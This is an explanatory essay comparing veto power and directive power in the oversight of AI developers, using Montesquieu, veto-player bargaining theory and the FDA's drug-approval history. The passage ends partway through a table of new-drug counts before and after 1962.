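# Veto power and directive power in the oversight of AI development

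## What is the difference between a power to block and a power to direct?

A body that oversees AI development can have the power to block, which lets it stop what a company proposes to do, or the power to direct, which lets it decide what the company does.

Suppose a company has finished a general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions about biology, and plans to sell it to the public. One overseer has only the power to refuse the release. If it does, the model stays on the company's servers, and the company can change it and ask again, or give up on it. Another overseer can order the company to prepare a version for the army's logistics staff that keeps the software skills but not the biology, and to deliver it by June. Both overseers may be worried about the same danger, such as the biology answers helping someone make a pathogen, but only the second can decide what the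 company makes next.

A *power to block*, or veto power, is authority only to forbid or stop a training run, release or use that someone else has proposed. A *power to direct*, or directive power, is authority to decide what developers build, for what purpose and for whom. Both definitions cover only what the overseer may lawfully order. The overseer's influence can extend further, since a company may change its plans merely because it expects a refusal.

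A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether the users are staff of the company that built it or outside customers. An overseer might be able to block only some of these activities. For example, one who can refuse only public releases leaves the company free to train the model and use it in-house.

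### Four tests

Real overseers rarely come labelled, and a statute may give one body a bit of each power. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. Who makes the proposal? A blocker has to wait for one. It cannot refuse a model that nobody has offered to train, and it cannot put a design of its own in the place of the one it refused. A director can start from a blank page.

2. What happens if the overseer is silent? Under a power to block, somebody else's project is already on the table, and silence either lets it through or holds it up, depending on how legislators wrote the rule. Where the overseer directs everything, silence means that there is no project.

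3. May the overseer name purposes? Forbidding a use is blocking, and prescribing one is directing. The gap narrows as the list of forbidden uses grows, because an overseer who forbids every purpose but one has picked the purpose.

4. May the overseer name recipients? A plain refusal keeps the model from everyone. An overseer who can say that one hospital may have the model and another may not, when both would use it equally safely, has begun to hand it out.

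Of these questions, the one about silence separates the two powers least clearly. A government that can order models from a private company but has not yet done so leaves the company to its own plans, much as an overseer with an unused power to block does. The question is more useful for measuring how strong a power to block is. If a project goes ahead unless the overseer objects, the overseer has to notice the danger and act in time. If the project needs approval first, the developer has to ask for it and may have to offer something in return.

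### Montesquieu on enacting and preventing

Montesquieu distinguished a power to direct from a power to block in book XI, chapter 6 of *Spirit of Laws*, first published in French in 1748, while describing the constitution of England. He called them the faculty of enacting (*faculté de statuer*) and the faculty of preventing (*faculté d'empêcher*), which a 1752 English translation renders as "power of resolving" and "power of rejecting". Enacting means ordaining something on one's own authority or amending what others have ordained, while preventing means annulling "a resolution taken by another". The tribunes at Rome, magistrates who protected the common people, had the power to prevent.

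Montesquieu had reasons for separating the power to enact laws from the power to reject them. Hereditary nobles might pursue their own interests and forget the people's, so on tax laws, where they had most to gain from corruption, they should be able to reject but not enact. The king needed a veto because otherwise the legislature would soon strip him of his powers, but if he could also enact laws, liberty would be lost. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, describes the king as having a veto over legislation but no power to take a positive part in making it.

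A veto of this kind can still affect what the laws contain. Troper, in *Separation of powers* (2013), an entry in a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, describes the king's power to block laws as an absolute veto and notes that every law needed the consent of king, Lords and Commons. Since their interests differed, a law could pass only as a compromise. Montesquieu saw that the three might deadlock instead. He answered that human affairs have to move, so the three would have to move together. This is a rather thin answer, and Vile describes him as dismissing the problem.

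A power to block can also be broad. The Roman tribunes could stop the orders of consuls and the deliberations of the Senate, as well as bills and elections, according to *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004), a study of how French jurists have read Montesquieu. Montesquieu thought the tribunes' power was faulty because it reached the execution of the laws as well as their making. In AI development, a veto could cover each new frontier model or every working decision inside a company, and the second kind could bring the company to a halt.

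Montesquieu's definitions have two consequences that matter for AI oversight. First, amending counts as enacting, so by his definitions an overseer who answers "yes, if you retrain it without the biology" has gone beyond preventing, even if the answer sounds like a qualified veto. Second, approving falls under the power to prevent. Montesquieu says that when someone who can reject a measure approves it, the approval only declares that he does not mean to use his power of rejecting.

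French jurists later disagreed about this last point, and their disagreement bears on whether a licence is just a veto. Raymond Carré de Malberg argued in 1920 that when a law cannot exist without the head of state's assent, the head of state becomes part of the lawmaking body. He considered a veto a lesser power, only a power to resist. He had in mind the French constitution of 1791, under which the king could delay a law but a third successive legislature could pass it without him. Charles Eisenmann replied that approving a law simply means not preventing it, so a right to approve gives exactly as much power as the right to refuse that it contains.

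Eisenmann seems to have the stronger argument about the content of the law. A person who can only accept or reject a law writes none of its text, just as an agency that can only grant or refuse a licence designs no part of the model. But Carré de Malberg's contrast does capture a difference in leverage, since a king whom the legislature can outwait is in a weaker position than one whose consent it needs. *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* adopts a definition that covers both cases, a power to deprive another body's decision of effect "temporarily or permanently" (in translation). Under that definition, an order to pause a training run for a month counts as blocking, just as an outright ban does.

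### Carpenter's three kinds of regulatory power

Anyone who reads about regulation will meet the phrase "directive power" in another sense. It comes from Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, and the most vivid event in building its reputation, Carpenter says in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), was an official's refusal to let thalidomide onto the US market. In an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), he sorts the agency's power into three kinds:

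- Directive power is the ability to order companies to do things. His examples are inspections and manufacturing requirements.
- Gatekeeping power comes from the ability to veto a new drug. It works even when the agency does nothing, because companies drop promising compounds partway through clinical trials when they expect a refusal, and the news seldom reports it.
- Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of a field. FDA officials established the three-phase system of clinical trials, and other countries copied it.

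Gatekeeping is close to the power to block, though Carpenter's term includes influence as well as authority. When a company abandons a compound because of the FDA's power, no official has told it what to develop instead. Conceptual power has a counterpart in AI, since whoever decides which tests count as evidence that a model is safe will affect how companies build models, whether or not they have a veto.

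The term "directive power" is likely to cause confusion. In *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), a critical review of Carpenter's book, former FDA official Henry Miller describes it as the ability to require a company or researcher to do something or to refrain from it. That covers any order to a firm, including an order to install a better lock. It also covers an order to stop a trial, which is blocking in the sense used here. Directing, as defined above, is much narrower because the overseer has to be choosing what developers build, for what purpose or for whom.

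In a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) contrasts the few agencies that can keep a product off the market with the many that can act only once it is there, by seizing goods, fining companies or making factories cut pollution. He calls this difference crucial, and it is, because a body with a veto over entry can gain a great deal of influence with modest resources. But it is a difference in when an agency can act, which is easy to mistake for the difference between blocking and directing. An overseer can block or direct both before and after a release.

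In the literature on supervising AI systems, the word "control" can cover both powers. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use a definition from management research on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Initiating is directing and terminating is blocking, so a proposal to put AI companies "under control" might mean either. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which in the same research means monitoring others without acting directly, but they argue that oversight meant to prevent failures needs some control behind it. They are writing about the supervision of AI systems, not AI companies, but the argument also applies to companies, because an inspector who can neither stop a release nor call on somebody who can is only able to observe.

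### Where common instruments fall

Most of the tools that a government might use on AI developers are either powers to block or powers to direct. A licence is permission that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model. A stop order halts a training run or release, and a recall withdraws a model already in use. A safety order requires a developer to add or repair a safeguard, but the developer still decides the system's purpose and users. A compulsory contract obliges a company to supply what the government asks for. Under allocation of access, officials decide which users get a model. In state-run development, the government builds the model itself or has a contractor build it to a government plan.

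| Instrument | Who proposes | If the overseer is silent | Names purposes? | Names recipients? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Developer | Project waits | No | No | Block |
| Stop order | Developer | Project goes ahead | No | No | Block |
| Recall | Developer | Model stays in use | No | No | Block |
| Safety order | Developer; overseer adds the safeguard | Project goes ahead unchanged | No | No | Between |
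| Compulsory contract | Overseer | Developer follows its own plans | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Allocation of access | Developer builds; overseer picks users | Developer picks users | Sometimes | Yes | Direct |
| State-run development | Overseer | No project | Yes | Yes | Direct |

These entries describe each instrument in its pure form. If an agency granted licences only to firms it favoured, for example, the "no" under recipients would no longer apply.

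Safety orders are hard to classify as either blocking or directing. Suppose the overseer tells the company in the opening example to add a filter that catches requests for help with pathogens. The overseer has then decided a small part of the product's design, which an overseer with only the power to block may not do. Montesquieu would call that amending. Yet the company still decides what the model is for and who may buy it. Much of what Carpenter calls directive power is of this sort, including his example of manufacturing requirements.

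In practice, it is hard to give an overseer a veto without also giving it the power to order safety measures. A body that can refuse a release can set conditions for approving it, and the developer will usually follow them. Issues in Science and Technology gives examples from drug regulation, where the FDA can dictate what a drug's label says, require further trials as a condition of approval, and impose risk-reduction plans that can severely limit how much of a drug the company sells. Under the label and trial requirements, the company still chooses which product to make. The risk-reduction plans are closer to directing the company, because a restriction on how a product reaches people can become a decision about which people get it.

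The same shift could easily happen with AI. An order to keep a model away from anonymous users is a safeguard, because any customer could satisfy it by giving a name. An order to sell only to twelve named firms may have the same justification, but it chooses the developer's customers. An order can reasonably be treated as a safety order if a developer that complies with it can still choose the model's purpose and sell to any customer who meets the safety conditions. Applying this test takes some judgement, since a safeguard can be so expensive that only one kind of customer is still worth serving. In the United States in 2026, a power to block turned into a power to direct.

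### Who directs when no overseer does

Carpenter finds it odd that a country as suspicious of bureaucracy as the United States lets a federal agency veto an established firm's authority to develop and market a product. The oddity depends on the firm having that authority in the first place. Firms also start out with the authority to direct AI development. Unless a government steps in, executives at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide which models to train, what the models should be good at and who can use them. Boards and investors can overrule these executives, and large customers can pressure them, but none of these groups is a public overseer.

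So a power to block lets the companies' executives keep deciding what to work on, while a power to direct gives some or all of that decision to officials. A veto will disappoint someone who distrusts the executives' aims and not just their caution. If the overseer refuses the biology model, the executives still decide whether to try again with a safer version or spend the computing power on something else.

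## What does veto-player theory say a blocker can achieve?

After a refusal, the company decides what to propose next, so what a blocker can achieve depends on what others propose. Political scientists have studied this mainly in legislatures, where a president, a second chamber or a coalition party can stop laws it did not write. Much of the vocabulary comes from George Tsebelis. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines veto players as individual or collective decision-makers "whose agreement is required for the change of the status quo". In Greece, only parliament has to agree to a new law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree, unless two-thirds majorities in both chambers override the president.

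The status quo in this definition is whatever remains in place if somebody refuses. Tsebelis notes in a footnote to *Veto Players* (2002) that "default outcome" would be more accurate, although in parliaments the two are usually the same. In AI development they can easily differ, because other companies keep releasing models while an overseer is refusing one.

A developer is also a veto player, since no new model appears unless a developer chooses to build one, and its staff may be another. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the theory to the American dispute over military AI and identifies employees, management and the government as the three veto players. Management and the government seem to have thought they were the only two, and the employees' protests caught them unprepared. The paper describes Tsebelis's framework as influential in comparative politics but contested.

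### One developer and one regulator

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how capable and how widely released the best available model is. The default is 2, which represents the older, weaker models already in use. A developer wants 9, and a regulator wants 5 because it values what a better model could do but fears making a very capable one available to everybody. Each dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from their ideal.

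A regulator that can direct chooses its ideal, 5. If it can only accept or refuse, it has to compare each offer with the default, 2. It will then take anything from 2 to 8, assuming it accepts offers that are just as good as the default. The developer knows this and offers 8, the highest value the regulator will accept.

So the regulator ends up exactly as far from its ideal as if there had been no new model. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the same result in a general model of bargaining over policies, where the blocker does no better than the default when the proposer knows its preferences. Without the regulator's veto, the developer would have released at 9, so the veto moved the outcome by one point, while the power to direct would have moved it by four.

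Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse this advantage in local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent who sincerely wants more money for schools, proposes a budget, and voters either approve it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. They cannot hold out for the middle voter's preferred budget because only the official may put a proposal on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal compare the official to a monopolist and prove that, as long as the fall-back is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get passed and may increase it.

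One of Romer and Rosenthal's illustrations is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis would choose the same size of new bridge whatever the old one's condition. They also suggested a test using school boards in Oregon, which could spend a certain amount without asking the voters. By law, this amount was a base related to the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. In many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, those districts would spend more than districts with a large base, because their voters had more to fear from rejecting a budget. They were still developing the statistical test when they published the prediction.

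A stricter default can produce a less cautious outcome. Suppose refusing the new model would leave the world at 1 instead of 2, perhaps because the law also takes older models off the market until the regulator approves a successor. The regulator would then accept anything up to 9, and the developer would get everything it wanted. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same worry about a bill in Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. If no majority would let a programme end, the agency running it could use the threat of zero funding to get a bigger budget.

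None of this affects a regulator that is content with the default, because it can keep refusing. The developer's advantage comes from the regulator wanting something better.

A similar problem could arise with a default that governments design on purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that enforce agreed rules on their own use. Any party whose approval is required for the rules could block the whole industry by withholding it. If the current rules expired, the chips would revert to a more restrictive set that still allowed small computations. According to the paper, such vetoes might be desirable because development would need the consent of all major stakeholders, but major states would find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. If that is right, Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning implies that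 those states would accept new rules they disliked to escape the restrictive ones, which would give whoever drafted the new rules more bargaining power.

### Adding more blockers

Tsebelis's main tool is the *winset*, the set of outcomes that all the veto players prefer to the default. On a single scale, it is the range that all of them accept. With two issues, such as how capable a model is and how well it is protected against theft, each player accepts the points inside a circle centered on its ideal outcome and passing through the default, and the winset is the area that all the circles share. A larger winset leaves more ways to change the default, and if the winset is empty, the default stays in place.

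Suppose a health agency, worried about pathogens, also gets a veto over the model. Its ideal is 3, just one point above the default, so it accepts only offers from 2 to 4. The developer now has to offer 4 instead of 8. That is much closer to the original regulator's ideal of 5, and the stricter agency's veto has helped the regulator more than its own did.

If an allied government whose ideal is 1 now gets a veto, it will accept nothing above 2. The outcome therefore stays at 2, even though the developer, the regulator and the health agency would all prefer 3.

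In Tsebelis's terms, adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it, and the winset shrinks as the players' ideals move further apart. A smaller winset also reduces the proposer's advantage. When the regulator was the only blocker, the developer could choose anything between 2 and 8, so it mattered a great deal who made the offer. The choice of proposer makes no difference once the allied government also has a veto.

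An extra veto sometimes changes nothing. After the health agency joins, the regulator could give up its veto and the developer would still offer 4, since any increase that satisfies both the agency at 3 and the developer at 9 also satisfies a regulator at 5. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for this result, in which a veto player whose ideal lies among those of the others has no effect on what can pass. To prove it in general, suppose that all the other players prefer some outcome X to the default, but the new player prefers the default. Consider the line of points equally distant from X and the default. The others' ideals are all on X's side of this line and the new player's ideal is on the other side, so it cannot lie among theirs.

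In his French example, a right-wing majority tried to legislate by government ordinance, and President Mitterrand refused to sign. A president from the majority's own side would have been absorbed as a veto player, and his signature would have been a formality. The majority got around Mitterrand by passing the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An AI developer might look for a similar way around a veto if, for example, public release needed approval but use inside the company did not.

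Because of absorption, counting vetoes is a risky way to judge a system of oversight. Five agencies whose heads all take their views from the same president may amount to one blocker, and so stop less than two agencies with really different concerns, which may stop nearly everything.

An overseer's internal voting rules also affect how easily it can block change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) expects less change when each collective veto player is more united, because a proposer has several possible majorities to draw on in a divided body that votes by simple majority. Absences can make change harder. If a licensing board needed the votes of more than half of all its members, and a third of them stayed away, about three quarters of those present would have to agree.

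Tsebelis supports the theory with evidence from the European Union. The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987, replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting on many matters. Each government lost its individual veto on those matters, and hundreds of laws followed within five years. He also found that countries with few veto players passed significant labour laws more often than countries with many. David Mayhew found evidence against the theory. American governments divided between the parties passed about as many important laws as united ones, although their veto players should be further apart. Tsebelis replies that even united governments need some support from both parties, because the filibuster lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. This is plausible, but it means that analysts can miscount the veto players even in a political system as familiar as the American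 one. They could do so more easily in AI oversight, where some vetoes are informal.

For Tsebelis, whether a system that resists change is better or worse than one that allows it depends on whether one likes the default. In the example, deadlock protects the public if the models at 2 are harmless. If they have a dangerous flaw and repairing it needs everybody's agreement, the same vetoes can block the repair. He adds that when veto players cannot agree on new laws, judges and officials gain freedom to make policy by interpreting the old ones, because the veto players cannot agree to overrule them either.

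Tsebelis traces the complaint that someone who can only block has too little power to Livy's history of Rome. Livy describes the tribunes as objects of contempt because "their power was shattering itself by their own veto". The tribunes, who are Montesquieu's example of a power to prevent, could only protest, while the other side held executive power.

### Blocking one proposal and blocking many

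A blocker can look weak in a single negotiation and still have a large effect over many. Cox and McCubbins make this argument about the majority party in the US House of Representatives in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). Some existing policies lie to the left of what the middle member of the House wants, and some to the right. Suppose a Democratic majority uses its committee chairs and speaker to block votes on every bill that would move policy rightward. Then every law the House passes moves policy leftward, even if the party never presses any member to change a vote. Cox and McCubbins call this a minimal form of agenda control, "just the power to block", and admit that the example exaggerates, since some policies are so far to the left that even Democrats would want to move them back.

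An AI overseer could affect the direction of development in the same way. If it blocked every model with strong hacking skills and approved tutoring models, developers would probably build more tutoring models, though the overseer could not order them to build one.

Cox and McCubbins distinguish negative rights, which let their holder delay or veto a proposal, from positive rights, which let their holder make or speed up a proposal. Coalition members have to trade these off, because more vetoes make it harder to get anything done, while more power to propose means that each partner suffers more from decisions the others push through. Partners who disagree a lot will therefore prefer vetoes, and those who mostly agree will trust one another with the power to propose.

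A chapter of *Setting the Agenda* describes the majority party's negative power, its power to block legislation, as unconditional. The party can use this power no matter how much its members disagree about policy, but its success in passing new laws depends on how much they agree. This seems to me the most useful part of the theory for AI.

 Governments that could never agree on what AI is for might still agree on a short list of things to stop.

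Later research supports the basic asymmetry, at least in legislatures. Kistner and Shor (2025), in *Opening the Gates*, write that passing bills is hard and killing them is easy, and they list studies of how bills are killed in Congress and in state legislatures. This is difficult to study because a bill that never reaches a vote leaves little trace of who wanted it. Thieme, in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, avoided this problem by using records from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on bills are filed whether or not the bill gets a vote. Thieme found substantial evidence of both partisan and non-partisan gatekeeping.

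### Blocking before the proposal exists

An overseer can step in before a developer trains a model or after the model is finished. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) compares two rules for collective decisions. Under gatekeeping, one actor decides at the start whether to keep the status quo or let others go ahead. Under an ordinary veto, the same actor accepts or refuses the finished proposal. The paper proves that gatekeeping is Pareto-inferior, which means switching to the veto would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

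For example, suppose on the scale from 0 to 10 that the regulator must decide whether to allow the training run and has no say afterwards. If it allows the run, the developer will release at 9, which is 4 points from the regulator's ideal of 5. If it forbids the run, the outcome stays at 2, which is only 3 points away, so the regulator forbids it. If the regulator instead had a veto over the release, the developer would offer 8, which is no worse for the regulator than 2 and far better for the developer. Both would be better off at 7 than at 2.

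Crombez and colleagues also looked for written gatekeeping rules in real governments and found them to be rare or nonexistent. Congressional committees may seem to be an exception, since they can hold back a bill. Once they release it, a majority can rewrite it. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) argues that committees still keep their influence because they can adjust the bill later, in the conference between the two chambers. An AI regulator with a veto over release could likewise let more training runs start, because it could still block the resulting models.

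The proof assumes that rejecting a finished proposal restores the status quo, so it does not establish when an AI overseer should step in. A rejected bill has no effect, but a trained model still exists after a regulator refuses to approve it, and its developer may use it in-house or lose it to thieves. Suppose that an unreleased model moves the outcome from 2 to 4. A very cautious regulator, whose ideal is 2, could have kept the outcome there by stopping the training run, but a veto over release can only keep it at 4. The case for stopping training therefore depends on how much harm an unreleased model can do.

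Whether stopping a training run is closer to a veto or to gatekeeping also depends heavily on what the developer has to submit. If the developer must describe the planned model in detail and keep to that description, the regulator is judging a proposal, so stopping the run is closer to a veto.

### When rivals move the default

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fall-back and that the proposer cannot change it. In AI, a developer's competitors can change the fall-back. If rivals outside the regulator's reach release models that bring the world to 7, the regulator can no longer keep it at 2 by refusing the original developer.

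| Default | Regulator (ideal 5) accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 |

With the default at 7, the regulator would gladly accept 5, but the developer has no reason to offer it. The regulator can still refuse 8 or 9, but it can no longer hold the outcome below 7. Vetoes from the health agency or the allied government wouldn't help, since they could only stop a further rise. Even a power to direct this one developer would not return the outcome to 5. The regulator would need authority over the rivals, for example to recall their models, and a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

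A smaller rise in the default helps the regulator. If rivals bring the world only to 4, the regulator has less to lose by refusing, so the developer has to lower its proposal from 8 to 6. Competition therefore improves the regulator's position until the default reaches the regulator's ideal, after which every further release by a rival leaves it worse off.

### What the developer knows

The developer could offer exactly 8 because it knew the regulator's ideal, but proposers often lack this information. Tsebelis mentions Charles de Gaulle, who lost a referendum in France in 1969. A developer that is unsure whether the regulator's limit is 8 or 6 may ask for less, so a regulator can gain by keeping its limit private. Publishing precise criteria for approval makes an overseer more predictable and easier to hold to account, but it also lets developers see how far they can go.

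*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies the best arrangement a proposer in this position could make if each kind of blocker had to prefer the outcome meant for it to both the default and the outcomes meant for other kinds. In practice, the proposer could offer a menu. For example, a developer might show the regulator three versions of a model and let it pick, which would give the regulator a little of the choice that normally belongs to the proposer.

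Developers can also make a new proposal after a refusal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) models a proposer who makes one offer after another and cannot promise to stop. If both sides are patient, the blocker's private knowledge can largely cancel the proposer's advantage, because a blocker that expects a better offer later has a reason to refuse the current one. Under some conditions, though, the proposer can instead do as well as if it could bind itself in advance. It does this by first making a deal that only blockers with little to gain would accept, then holding out for more from the rest.

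Tsebelis notes that Britain's House of Lords, which can delay laws but not veto them, has killed some bills by delaying them until an election, and that a lower house in a hurry may make concessions to avoid such delays. He acknowledges that his framework cannot explain this because it leaves out impatience. Few AI developers are likely to be patient while rivals are releasing models, so the theory may underrate an overseer that can only pause a release for a month or two. The theory also leaves out promises on other issues, which Tsebelis excludes because they would make almost any outcome acceptable to somebody. The example leaves out a regulator's ability to attach conditions to its approval.

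### Whether the developer obeys

Every result so far assumes that the developer obeys a refusal. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer will ignore it and release at 9 anyway. Refusing would then leave the regulator either 3 or 4 points from its ideal, 3.5 on average, so it would accept an offer of 8.5. Weak enforcement leaves the regulator worse off even when the developer never defies a refusal, because both sides bargain knowing that it could.

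*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) examines three regimes that depend on vetoes: nuclear nonproliferation, research ethics boards, and export controls. It concludes that a veto over AI would have to be binding, with automatic penalties, because recommendations and voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". That is a strong conclusion to draw from three cases, and the paper credits all three regimes with only partial success, so even a binding veto would not guarantee control. More practically, it observes that these regimes apply their vetoes where control is still possible. Nonproliferation rules, for example, restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. In AI, chips that enforce rules on their own use would offer one such point of control, but only for computations large enough for the rules to cover.

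## What does drug approval show about a power to block?

The FDA has had a binding veto over the sale of new drugs in the United States since 1938, long enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of a power to block. It cannot order a company to develop a drug, and Congress needed two laws, 24 years apart, to make even the veto reliable.

### What happened when the agency stayed silent

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to apply first, with reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing process and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless officials refused it or extended the review, which they could do to 180 days. The company had the burden of proof, so officials could refuse a drug for lack of information about its safety, without showing that it was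 dangerous.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who joined the FDA in August 1960, explains in an account of her career on the FDA website that a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the reviewer had no objection or simply forgot about the application. Reviewers got a reminder on day 59 because the staff feared that somebody might be "asleep at the switch", and Kelsey understood that a drug had once got through that way. Only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewed applications, several of them half-time. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

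In September 1960 Kelsey's supervisors gave her an application they expected to be easy, for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in much of Europe. She found that the American applicant, Merrell, made claims its evidence did not support. Many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports it had submitted were closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA's chemist, who could read German, found problems with the chemistry and mistakes in the translations. Its pharmacologist asked whether the drug had looked safe in animals only because they absorbed so little of it.

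Kelsey told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found incomplete. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful and possibly irreversible nerve condition after taking thalidomide for some time. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application, as Global Health NOW recounts. By then thalidomide had harmed thousands of children in the countries that allowed it.

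Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by asking for better evidence until the harm became obvious in other countries, which took luck as well as persistence. Her first objections had nothing to do with birth defects. She also had to write to Merrell each time the 60 days were about to run out, because the drug could have gone on sale if she had done nothing.

Congress passed the Drug Amendments unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later, according to the FDA. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, nobody may sell a new drug until the government has approved it. Officials have 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if they miss the deadline, the drug stays off the market. This is an example of approval regulation, in which a company needs permission and must submit the results of required tests to get it.

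To see why the new default mattered so much, suppose the agency receives 100 applications, ten of them for dangerous drugs, and its staff have time to examine only 80. Under the 1938 rule, the 20 unexamined drugs go on sale, and on average two of them are dangerous. Under the 1962 rule, all 20 wait, so the two dangerous drugs hurt nobody, but patients go without the 18 safe ones.

A heavier fine for selling drugs without permission would have changed neither number, because a company whose application had taken effect already had permission. Officials also have to find and prove a violation before a fine can work. A company waiting for approval loses sales every day until it satisfies the agency, and the agency doesn't have to prove anything. Before 1962, an overworked reviewer helped the applicant. Afterwards, the applicant needed the reviewer to finish, so it had a strong reason to submit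 whatever the reviewer wanted.

The effects of the default are hard to isolate because the same law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sleeping pill and might well have passed such a test.

### How a veto shaped research

After 1962 a company had to work out, years in advance, what evidence would persuade the FDA. The law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts but let the agency decide what those words meant. It also extended the agency's authority to the start of human testing. A company needed an exemption to ship an unapproved drug across state lines, even to researchers, and the agency could now require animal tests, record-keeping and regular reports as conditions of the exemption.

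The phases of clinical trials developed around these requirements. A company usually tests a drug for safety in a small group of people, then looks for signs that it works in a bigger group, and then runs large trials to confirm the effect. In learninghealthadam's *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a former FDA official says Carpenter's central insight is this conceptual power, which extends to the meaning of "safe and effective".

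According to Kathleen Boozang's Jotwell review of *Reputation and Power*, the agency managed this by working closely with academic scientists to raise its own standards, and companies had to expand their scientific staff and methods to keep up. Kelsey had been shocked by the quality of some of the research she saw in 1960. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about as thick as a city phone book, and later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes.

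A company that hopes to sell a drug in the United States has good reason to design its trials for the FDA wherever it runs them. Carpenter told Harvard Gazette that much of what research universities around the world do depends on the agency's rules and discussions. Boozang also reports his claim that the agency "rules the entire global pharmaceutical market". That is an exaggeration if it means that the FDA decides what other countries may sell, because thalidomide had shown that it does not.

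The FDA also influences companies through advice that they are free to ignore. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian methods for drug and vaccine trials, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that such guidance isn't binding because the agency wants to stay flexible about what it approves. Companies still welcome it, because trials are so expensive and slow that they would rather have a set of rules than negotiate every decision.

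This influence affects how companies test drugs much more than which drugs they test. A standard of proof, however well designed, will not produce a treatment for a rare disease if no company expects to make money from one. Boozang adds that the agency has shrewdly stayed out of arguments about drug prices.

High standards can still affect which products companies develop. Miller complains in Issues in Science and Technology that FDA leaders have sometimes demanded evidence that a new drug is better than existing ones, although the law requires only that it be safe and effective. A company that expects this demand may well give up on a drug that would only match its competitors.

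### Why approval weakened the agency's hand

The FDA had much less leverage once a drug was on the market. Under the 1962 law, the government could withdraw an approval only after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and it had to state the findings behind its decision. The drug stayed on sale during this process. Only the secretary of the FDA's parent department, or an acting secretary, could suspend an approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health, and the secretary could not delegate this power to the FDA.

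Approval reversed the effect of delay, which had kept a drug from patients but now kept it in use. The company also had less reason to cooperate, because it already had what it wanted from the agency. Withdrawing a drug can also be awkward for officials, who may have to admit that they or their colleagues should not have approved it. Carpenter's chapter on the period after approval is titled "The other side of the gate", according to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue.

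Congress has since narrowed the gap, for instance by letting the FDA dictate labels that it once had to negotiate. But a power to block is still strongest just before the agency gives permission, and an agency that expects to learn more about a product later has to secure in advance the means to act on that knowledge. The 1962 law partly did this by requiring companies to keep records of experience with their approved drugs and report it to the government.

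### What did the stricter rules cost?

An agency with a veto can make the mistake of approving a bad drug or of keeping a good one from patients. Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, argues that officials fear the first mistake far more. A harmful drug has identifiable victims, and reporters and members of Congress will ask who approved it. Patients who die because the agency held up a drug seldom know the drug existed. Officials who want to protect their careers therefore tend to delay or refuse approval.

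Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of this caution. The number of new drugs fell sharply after the 1962 amendments:

| Period | Drugs with a new active ingredient, per year | Other new drugs, per year | All new drugs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39 | 303 | 342 |
| 1955–1958 | 42 | 352 | 394 |
| 1959–1962 | 44 | 239 | 283 |
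| 1963–1966 | 17 | 120 | 137 |
| 1967–1970 | 15 | 69 | 84 |

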